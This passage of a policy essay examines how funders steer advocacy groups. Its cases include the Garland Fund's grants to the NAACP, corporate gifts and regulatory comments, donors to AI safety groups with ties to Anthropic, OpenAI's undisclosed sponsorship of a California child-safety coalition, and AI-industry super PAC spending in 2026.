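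Lawmakers would do better to examine the clauses on which a sincere campaigner and an incumbent would disagree than to judge whether Amodei is sincere. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated this autumn, which was weaker than one already before Congress, is better evidence of what the company wants than either essay. Lawmakers can also remove the profit from a rule while keeping its protection, as Congress did in 1989 when it taxed the CFC windfall without first deciding why DuPont had changed its mind.

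## How funding changes what advocacy groups ask for

Lawmakers can learn which clauses matter to sincere campaigners only by asking them. A leading AI company, or a wealthy person close to one, could weaken that check by funding the groups that lawmakers consult. The groups might then change what they ask for without anyone telling them to.

### How a patron steers without giving orders

The simplest way funding affects advocacy is by changing which groups lawmakers hear from, without changing any group's views. When a funder supports only groups it already agrees with, those groups can hire staff and return a congressional office's call the same day, while others can't. After a few years, lawmakers hear a different mix of opinion. The funder may not intend this. *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2025), on HistPhil, a blog about the history of philanthropy, explains that American tax law steers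 foundations away from labor unions and toward lawsuits, so a foundation that cares about workers may end up funding lawsuits instead of unions.

Funders also reward some topics over others. If a group runs five programs and has a grant for one, that program will get the best staff. Grants also favor professionals over members, since someone has to write the proposals and progress reports. Big foundations tend to prefer expertise and the persuasion of elites to mass participation, according to HistPhil's *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026). A group that lives on dues has to keep its members happy to protect its income, while one that depends on a few foundations has to please their program officers.

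Self-censorship is harder to detect because the funder need not threaten anything. A director might soften a sentence in a report because a grant is up for renewal in the spring. Occasionally a funder is explicit. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) describes how the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, lost its funding from Peabody Coal after it criticized fossil fuels to the Environmental Protection Agency. When the branch president asked why, the company answered, "We only give money to our friends." Other branches with corporate donors could infer that similar criticism might lose them funding too.

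The Tea Party's sponsors gave local groups almost no money, so they had little financial influence over what those groups asked for. The NAACP's early history is a better test of how funding affects an advocacy group's demands.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that a private funder captured the NAACP's agenda. Her evidence comes from the papers of the NAACP and its biggest early funder.

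The NAACP, founded in 1909, focused mainly on lynching and mob violence for its first two decades. It got an anti-lynching bill through the House, but the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won a Supreme Court ruling that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair.

The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate, had refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, who founded the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it to a board of left-wing activists. The Fund's first grants to the NAACP, in 1922 and 1923, totaled $3,365.50 and paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill. No foundation or large donor had supported the NAACP before.

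Garland had told the directors not to use grants to control any group's policy, and at first they only responded to applications. In May 1929, frustrated with the results, they stopped taking applications and began designing projects themselves. The committee on civil rights had three members: James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the Fund's only Black director, and two white directors, Morris Ernst and Lewis Gannett. In 1924 Johnson had given the Fund five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and fairer school funding last. In October 1929 the committee asked for about $300,000, mostly for lawsuits over schools, voting, railroads and juries, with $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget.

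The board wanted something cheaper, and in March 1930 Ernst pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a version costing $100,000. White asked Johnson for advice. Johnson replied that Ernst seemed to want the "legalistic" plans and that White ought to submit the NAACP's own. White then told Ernst that if he said specifically what was wanted, "I will give you what you want". White sent the draft with a covering letter disclaiming any "pride of authorship". The final plan covered schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, and left out the campaign against lynching. The board passed it six to five. The Fund then took three of the five seats on the committee that oversaw the grant.

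Francis also read the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often each issue came up. Racial violence came up most often every year until 1931, when mentions of education rose sharply.

The letters are strong evidence that the NAACP's leaders wrote a plan to suit a funder they needed. They are weaker evidence that the funder caused the focus on education. White complained to Ernst about vagueness, not about schools, and the plan still had four subjects. Much of the narrowing was due to the Depression, which wrecked the Fund's investments. In 1933 its board approved only $10,000 of a requested $20,000. Charles Hamilton Houston, by then the NAACP's own lawyer, decided that this was too little for two national campaigns and chose schools. *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*, by the historian John Fabian Witt (2022), puts the whole grant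 at barely $30,000. Lynching had also become less common. The Tuskegee Institute, which kept the standard count, recorded 83 in 1919 and 10 in 1929. That gave the NAACP its own reason to shift its focus, although the minutes suggest the NAACP's board had not yet done so.

The main objection to the capture reading is that the NAACP chose this path. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, argues that Johnson, White and the writer W.E.B. Du Bois deliberately tied Black interests to those of white workers, because the country was nearly 90% white and neither major party offered Black Americans real power. The lawsuits were meant to help Black workers organize by educating them, protecting them from violence and bringing state tax money into their communities. In Balkinization's *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025), the law professor Michelle Adams calls it facile to treat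 the school cases as a middle-class project of elite lawyers and philanthropists.

Francis accepts that the NAACP acted strategically but calls this explanation incomplete because it relies too much on what foundation executives wrote about Black leaders' wishes and leaves out how unequal the two sides were. Du Bois, whom historians often credit with the turn to education, distrusted grants that required cooperation with white boards. The 1930 grant left out Du Bois's magazine.

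Both sides can be partly right, since a group can choose freely among options that a funder has narrowed. Johnson's 1924 recommendations suggest that the NAACP would have made fighting violence its priority if it had received $100,000 with no conditions. The campaign it ran instead led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools, so a movement can be diverted and still win a major victory. The Garland Fund had no commercial stake in the outcome. Its directors admired the NAACP but thought they knew better, and a sincere AI company, or a donor who made a fortune at one, could easily think the same way about the groups it funds.

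### Whether money leads protest or follows it

The Garland Fund predated the mass protests of the civil rights era by decades. *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, examined foundation grants during and after those protests. It found that foundations increased their grants mostly in response to the protests, which Black communities had started with their own resources. Most of the money went to moderate organizations with professional staff, and little to the groups that organized protests.

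Jenkins and Eckert used the term "channeling" for the way foundation grants shifted the civil rights movement from street protest toward office-based work. Foundations did not create the movement or simply buy it off. The shift probably helped turn protest victories into enforceable rights, but it may also have left the movement less able to mobilize people again. Herbert Haines had found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as other groups became more radical, because the radicals made the moderates look worth funding.

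Francis expects funders to have the most influence when an organization is young and has few donors, or when it is in financial trouble. The small AI safety groups fit that description. If Jenkins and Eckert's pattern holds for them too, the alarm of September 2026 should bring in money, mostly for policy organizations in Washington rather than protest groups such as PauseAI. Gates's complaint in November that the grassroots groups were still very underfunded fits that forecast, though two months is too short a time to test it.

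### Corporate gifts and regulatory comments

These histories involve foundations whose directors believed in the cause. *Hall of Mirrors* is the best evidence on companies. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to accept public comments and respond to the main ones. Bertrand and colleagues matched nearly a million comments that organizations filed between 2003 and 2016 to tax records of grants from foundations linked to the largest American companies. Their data cover 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received grants and commented at least once.

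The researchers asked whether a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company in the calendar year the company's foundation gave it money, or the year after. Health charities get money from drug companies and would comment on drug rules even without it, so the researchers compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself in other years.

They then measured whether the two comments resembled each other. A program turned each comment into a list of word counts and gave more weight to words that few other comments used, so that "methanol" counted for much more than "regulation". It compressed the lists so that words which tend to appear together counted as related. Each comment became a set of numbers, or vector, and the similarity of two comments *a* and *b* was the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

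similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Two comments score near 1 if they cover the same mix of subjects, whatever their length, and near 0 if they share none. The researchers rescaled the scores so they could state differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores usually vary.

| Outcome when the company had recently given money | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Chance that the company and the nonprofit commented on the same rule | 76% higher, or 46% with the strictest controls |
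| Similarity of their comments | 6.1% of a standard deviation higher |
| Similarity between the company's comment and the agency's explanation of the final rule, if the nonprofit also commented | 16% of a standard deviation higher |
| Number of times the explanation named the company, if the nonprofit also commented | 33% more, at agencies that usually name commenters |

The first result is the most convincing, though such overlaps occur in only 0.175% of all possible combinations of company, nonprofit and year, and remain rare even after a 76% increase. With the strictest controls, gifts made the year after a comment had no connection with it, which is hard to explain if the two organizations merely shared interests. The link was also stronger in industries dominated by a few companies, as advanced AI is.

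The evidence that gifts changed what nonprofits wrote is weaker. An increase of 6.1% of a standard deviation is small, and it is statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold. Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was, in case nonprofits were using a donor's vocabulary to argue against that donor. Gifts had no consistent relationship with tone, so such opposition is unlikely, but donors and recipients also did not become more alike in tone.

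Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for nonprofits' agreement with their corporate donors. Nonprofits may sell their comments, or a company may find a nonprofit that already agrees with it and pay for the staff time to say so. The data can't show which is right, though the researchers doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely to moments of natural agreement. Either way, an official could be misled, because the company and the nonprofit would appear independent when one was funding the other.

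The study has other limitations. An agency may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it, so similarity between the argument and the agency's explanation at most suggests that the agency paid attention to it. The study controlled for lobbying expenditure by agency but not by rule. It also lacked data on gifts that companies made directly or that executives made personally.

Some individual cases are clearer. Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the NAACP's Florida conference. In 2014 the conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material, and the state commission cited them when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90%. The Gay & Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation endorsed AT&T's plan to merge with T-Mobile without disclosing that AT&T's foundation had given it money. The group's president and six board members resigned after the funding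 became public.

Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that only about 6.3% of corporate charitable giving is politically motivated. That amount is still two and a half times what companies' political action committees contribute to campaigns each year.

### Who pays for AI safety advocacy

AI safety groups have depended far more on a few rich donors than on corporate foundations, and several of those donors have ties to Anthropic.

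The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another important source of grants. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, although most of that group's money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum.

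Moskovitz signed a pledge in 2010 to give away most of his fortune, which means much of any gain on his Anthropic shares should end up as grants. That makes personal greed a poor explanation, but a donor may still come to see Anthropic's success as good for AI safety, because its backers have more to give to the cause if it prospers.

Companies also give directly, mostly for research. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. OpenAI also paid Epoch AI, a research institute, to create a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath, under a contract that kept Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known that OpenAI was paying, and Epoch apologized. Anthropic's largest known gift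 to advocacy went to Public First, a network that spends money on elections.

The wealth of company employees could soon dwarf all of this. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has said it will match many of its employees' donations of shares. In *The Flood*, written in summer 2026, Leicht expected many people who care about AI safety to become very rich within months as their companies went public. He worries that too few organizations are ready for the money. A donor who wants to influence Washington needs a group with a reputation and experienced staff, and only a handful of safety groups have both. Those groups get the money, build a longer record with it and become the obvious choice for the next donor, so selection happens here too without anyone planning it.

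Leicht found that the donors disagree widely. Some want the most advanced models kept inside the companies, others want them released to the public in stages, and some favor nationalization. So their funding would not automatically lead to the licensing law that an incumbent wants. But most of those views would have no organization to represent them. He adds that established safety groups often distrust sympathetic newcomers who don't share their general outlook, and warn others against them.

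His main example is a draft preemption bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte published in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and overridden many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements attacking Trahan for it. The group is tied to Anthropic's money, and its opposition to something the industry had long asked for may not show independence, because Anthropic had itself opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

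### Accusations about Anthropic's allies

Two investigations in autumn 2026 claimed that the public alarm about AI came from a connected network. On September 17 the Washington Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. On October 29 the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, published Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

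Crozier's charge that allies of Anthropic back organizations warning about AI is partly true, since Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in the company and also fund safety groups. That is a conflict of interest, which the groups should disclose. But the word "allies" is a problem because these ties don't show that Anthropic chose the groups or what they would say, particularly as both donors were funding work on AI risk before the company existed.

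Wang describes a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists. Their movement tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff. Wang starts from the July open letter in which about 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organizational support, which the organizers disclosed.

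The links Wang traces are mostly biographical. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the effective altruists' online forum since 2015 and worked for a philanthropy that had received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so it is an odd background for someone leading a slowdown campaign. Adler also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First. The donation shows that Adler and Anthropic support some of the same politics, but the money went from Adler to the committee.

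Wang also writes that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced AI bills days after the OpenAI incident that prompted the letter, had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates. The OpenSecrets rankings Wang cites combine gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee, so they reflect employees' sympathies as well as the company's wishes.

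Wang's point about Encode's funding is stronger. Encode's website lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter, so a major Anthropic investor helps pay for a group that lobbies on AI law. To show capture, Wang would also need to show that Encode changed its position to suit that investor or Anthropic. The evidence suggests it didn't, since Anthropic was asking for amendments that weakened California's 2024 safety bill while Encode was co-sponsoring it.

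In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other nonprofits that had criticized its corporate restructuring, looking for evidence that Elon Musk was backing them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Musk had not funded the group.

The groups' treatment of Anthropic is better evidence of whether they have been captured than their connections are. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18 ahead of the company's stock market listing, accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI it calls dangerous, weakening its safety promises and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both signed it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined too. Open Philanthropy, a funder friendly to Anthropic, had given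 millions of dollars to both Soares's institute and the Center for AI Safety, but this did not keep them from criticizing the company.

Some of the signatories have commercial interests of their own, though. One co-founded Musk's company xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and another co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models that licensing might hurt. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, became an adviser to xAI in 2023, so a group that attacks one incumbent may still have ties to another.

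### When the movement builds the company

The links between Anthropic and the safety groups could also exist because the movement created the company. Its founders were worried about AI risk years before they started it, as Dario Amodei's 2013 debate shows. They raised their first money from donors who shared that worry and hired people from the same circles. On this account, shared friends, funders and opinions are to be expected, and they are weak evidence that the company now controls the groups.

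This reading answers the charge that Anthropic invented the movement, but Anthropic can still steer it. Former colleagues of its staff may trust the company when they shouldn't, and campaigners who expect to work there one day, or whose partners already do, have a reason to be polite. Grant records would not reveal these influences. They can only help show whether a group's demands changed after it received money, which Francis checked by comparing minutes from before and after the grant.

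There is much clearer evidence so far that funding has affected which groups grow than that it has changed what any group asks for. PauseAI still wants a pause, although Amodei rejects one. But the groups with the staff to comment on a bill are mostly those that professional funders like, and they are more likely to ask for audits and reporting than for a halt. Leading AI companies could accept that outcome without having funded it.

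### Groups that refuse company money

Some organizations have rules against taking money from the industry. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and often criticizes the extinction debate, does not take corporate donations. Encode publishes a list of its supporters, which lets outsiders look for conflicts, as Wang did, but does not restrict who may give.

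An advocacy group that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them. METR, for example, needs access to the companies' unreleased models and has accepted free computing from them. A company that disliked a report could be slower to share its next model. A ban on corporate gifts also may not cover an engineer who sells shares after a stock market listing and makes a personal donation. That donor would have strong opinions about AI safety, years of loyalty to one company and perhaps many shares left to sell.

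## Groups that pose as grassroots

A nonprofit that refuses company money can still support a company's campaign without knowing it. Its director may sign on to a coalition with "parents" or "kids" in its name, unaware that a company pays for the coalition and helped write its demands. An organization that hides or plays down its sponsor is a front group. Donors can influence genuine groups too, but those groups have members who can object, which a front group may lack.

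### How a company builds one

The sponsor of a front group supplies the money and usually hires a public affairs firm to set it up. The firm picks a name that suggests the group represents the public, or some sympathetic part of it, and recruits endorsers with good reputations to support a policy the sponsor has already chosen. These endorsers can only sign or decline, whereas members of a real coalition argue about what to demand before they publish it.

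In 1993 Philip Morris paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to start the National Smokers Alliance. Recruiters signed up smokers in places like bars and bowling alleys, and the group eventually claimed three million members. Many members resented smoking bans, but they had not chosen the group's leaders or its targets.

In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), UCLA sociologist Edward Walker used interviews, surveys and public records to study firms that organize public participation for paying clients. About 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, appeared on the firms' client lists. Companies typically hired them to respond to a regulation, a protest or a controversy. The firms look for people who probably already agree with the client and make it easy for them to contact a politician, and they rarely try to change anyone's mind.

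Walker doesn't regard all of this as fake. He considers a campaign astroturf if it pays people to take part, invents supporters or conceals its sponsor. In 2009 a Washington firm working on behalf of a coal industry group sent a Virginia congressman forged letters against a climate bill, some of them in the name of a local NAACP branch. The congressman voted for the bill anyway, which fits Walker's finding that deceptive campaigns are often ineffective. A House committee investigated the letters.

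### What the experiments found

Hiding a group's sponsor seems to sway ordinary readers, at least briefly. For *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Charles Cho and three colleagues created websites for invented organizations and had students read them. Some students saw a grassroots environmental group's site, while others saw one modelled on industry front groups, which cast doubt on the human causes of climate change. Those who saw the front group's site came away less certain about what causes global warming and whether people are responsible. However, the two kinds of site made different arguments, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the sponsor.

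In 2007, Michael Pfau and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of hiding a sponsor. Messages from corporate front groups shifted opinion toward the sponsor's position in the short term. When the researchers revealed the sponsor, the campaign became less effective and tended to backfire on the company.

Warning people in advance gives them only limited protection against fake grassroots messages. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments written to look like the views of ordinary internet users. The comments changed people's opinions and made them less certain of them. Of three kinds of advance warning, only the one that rebutted the specific arguments worked, and its effect did not last.

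Exposing a front group also hurts groups that did nothing wrong. Walker and Andrew Le reported in *Poisoning the Well* (2023) that people who learned an advocacy group was a corporate front then had less trust in advocacy groups in general.

These experiments measured ordinary people's opinions, but a front group in a fight over a bill mostly needs to impress legislators. A legislator's staff can call the organizations on a list of endorsers and ask why they signed. The endorsers are therefore both the front group's main asset and the people most likely to expose it, as OpenAI found in California.

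### Two rival measures

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom was considering two bills about children and companion chatbots, which are built to keep up a relationship with the user. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. CalMatters (2025) reported that child safety groups withdrew their support after amendments that they thought conceded too much to the industry.

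Two of those groups, Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, backed AB 1064 instead. Common Sense Media, a large nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored the bill. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

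It then proposed a ballot measure that revived much of the vetoed bill and added a ban on students' smartphones in schools. Californians can pass laws directly if enough voters sign a petition to put a measure on the ballot. On December 5 the Sacramento lawyer Thomas Hiltachk, as formal proponent, filed a rival measure for OpenAI's side, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*. It largely repeated SB 243, which was already law.

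The mild measure restated an existing law and would have served no purpose without a clause that both measures contained. According to Ballotpedia (2025), each would void other AI safety measures on the same ballot, and the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the strict measure by getting more people to vote for the mild one, without asking anyone to vote against child safety.

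### The agreement of January 2026

Neither measure reached the voters. On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had worked together on guidelines and teaching materials in 2024, announced a merged proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the Act's author, but in the state's files the Act is Amendment 1 to OpenAI's December measure and came from Hiltachk's law firm. This doesn't settle who wrote the text, since amending a measure already on file is quicker than starting again, but the merged proposal did go forward under OpenAI's filing rather than the nonprofit's.

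Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described the appeal of a partner that parents and lawmakers trusted, telling KQED that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said he would use whatever strategy got child safety rules passed. He had just lost to the industry's lobbyists, and a ballot fight with OpenAI would have been expensive.

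Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) went well beyond SB 243. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, assess the risks to children every year, offer parental controls, alert parents to signs of serious danger, and pay for annual independent audits. Companies could not have aimed advertising at children or sold their data without a parent's consent. But the text no longer included the school phone ban or a prohibition on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk, CalMatters (2026) reported.

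The definitions narrowed the duties considerably. Companies had to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm", which meant significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The measure also covered content that promotes eating disorders or emotional dependence, but mostly required "reasonable" steps against it. For eating disorders, those steps only had to fit the risks a company had documented, which were risks of physical injury. The measure restricted romantic role-play with a child only if it was sexually explicit, told the child to do something sexual, or materially interfered with the child's real relationships.

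Only the state attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct. The full audit reports would have stayed confidential. The legislature could have amended the Act only by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only in ways that furthered its purposes.

### Recruiting the coalition

A committee called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition campaigned for the proposal. Most of what is known about its recruiting comes from a San Francisco Standard investigation published on April 1, 2026. The fullest summary is a post on a VPN company's blog, *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), which reports that three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on January 8, the day before the agreement became public. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* adds that the Standard described the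 coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, and that The Wall Street Journal had reported a $10 million pledge to promote the Act.

In February the coalition's consultants emailed child safety groups and described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer. By March the small print was gone. The consultants now asked groups to endorse general principles for keeping children safe with AI, and they named legislators' offices as collaborators. The legislators told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

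Its website listed 14 member organizations when it launched on March 17, and did not mention OpenAI. Two of them resigned when they learned who was paying. A third first heard of the connection to OpenAI when the Standard's reporter called. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails misleading. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join, according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*.

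OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign finance form from January 22, lists the committee under a registered name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". A director who searched campaign filings could have found it. The committee followed the disclosure rules but left OpenAI's name off the pages that its recruits would read. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence on politics, told the Standard that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The coalition also meets Walker's test because it concealed its sponsor, though nobody has shown that it paid or invented its members.

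### The reaction, and OpenAI's answer

Other advocates had criticized the measure itself before the recruiting story broke. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California wrote to lawmakers that its narrow definition of harm ignored children's mental and emotional distress. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that CITED's director, John Bennett, objected that Steyer had negotiated alone, without the groups that had been lobbying alongside Common Sense Media. Bennett also worried that the two-thirds rule would make the law too hard to revise, given how quickly chatbots change.

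After talks with these critics in February, the sponsors put the measure on hold and tried to get the legislature to adopt the same framework. In March, a coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2026) still wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the initiative completely. The coalition noted in its letter that at least seven families had sued the company over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

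EPIC's complaint that the Act limited families' ability to sue is only partly right. The Act kept the right to sue that SB 243 had created, and it preserved a child's individual claims for actual harm under other state laws, but not class actions. It also gave families no way to sue over violations of its new duties.

Several critics also noticed that Sam Altman chairs World, a company that sells age verification based on biometric scans. But few companies would have needed to buy World's product, because the Act would have let them estimate ages with their own software or rely on a signal from the phone's operating system or app store.

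OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. The closest it has come to a public answer is *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), which condemns "tactics like astroturfing" and promises that the company will argue "in our own name". The post does not mention the coalition, but it says OpenAI has given nothing to super PACs or to "political candidates or campaigns". The coalition was a state ballot committee, so funding it does not contradict the claim about super PACs. The claim about campaigns is true only if a campaign for a ballot measure does not count as a political campaign.

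### What became of the measure

The sponsors eventually dropped the initiative. Two bills took up its subject, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes both as building on its framework. Only Padilla's SB 1119 became law. The table compares the July version of that bill with the initiative.

| | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, January 2026 | SB 1119, July 2026 |
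|---|---|---|
| Harm to children it addresses | Significant physical injury | Also severe psychological harm, financial harm, serious invasions of privacy and discrimination |
| Who can go to court over the new duties | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and families of children who suffer harm |
| Largest penalty | $1,000 per violation, $10,000 if willful | $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
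| Parents can switch off access for children | Under 13 | Under 16 |
| Vote needed to amend it later | Two thirds of both houses | A simple majority |

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. It was named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The final version let families sue over some violations, such as harmful outputs and failures to refer a child to crisis services, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

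OpenAI endorsed the bill on August 31. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, wrote that the bill built on measures the company had already supported, including the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

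## Election spending by AI companies on opposite sides

OpenAI's coalition in California could only ask legislators for their support, while a committee that pays for election advertising can affect whether legislators keep their seats. In the United States, such a committee is usually a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, one with ties to people at OpenAI and the other to Anthropic, spent on opposite sides of the debate over AI rules.

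### How campaign money can steer a cause

Most congressional districts reliably elect the same party, so that party's primary often decides who wins the seat. Few people vote in primaries, and many of those voters know little about the candidates, so advertising has more effect there than in the general election. If donors fund a candidate who wants audits and ignore one who wants to halt AI training, they help decide who will speak for AI safety in Congress. Campaigners who wanted a halt may then have only the candidate who wants audits to work with.

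Politicians can also learn from the spending which positions the industry will tolerate. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, helped lead the effort to pass the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties. The industry network Leading the Future supported the final law but spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

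The threat of election spending can influence politicians even if no one carries it out. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $200 million on candidates of both parties in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major bill the industry wanted. Fairshake's ads in an earlier campaign never mentioned cryptocurrency, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. A super PAC can therefore punish a politician for a popular position by attacking them on another issue, which matters for AI because most voters want more regulation.

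### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates of both parties and side with David Sacks on regulation. Its main demand is a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Other donors include the investor Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity.

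Leading the Future resembles Fairshake partly because some of the same people built it. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive behind the agreement with Common Sense Media, had a large part in creating Fairshake and later helped set up the new network. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads it, was Fairshake's main spokesman.

OpenAI says it does not direct Leading the Future and that the Brockmans donated personally. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of the network's operatives described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. By June OpenAI was supporting tougher state measures and mandatory federal reviews of advanced models. Whether or not anyone planned it, the company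 could take credit for those positions while its president's money paid for attacks on a lawmaker who had wanted to go further.

The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who received an offer, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, connected the nonprofit to two accounts on X. One mocked "doomers", a dismissive name for people who fear AI. The other posted as an extreme doomer and shared a picture of an assault rifle. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the nonprofit had a much cheaper way to damage the movement than defeating its candidates.

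OpenAI's employees became a serious obstacle. In May they pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with the network, and the company published its statement on June 1. By July seven employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival committee (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). At the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the pressure using internal Slack messages. Experienced AI researchers are scarce and can easily move to a competitor, so executives have to care what they think.

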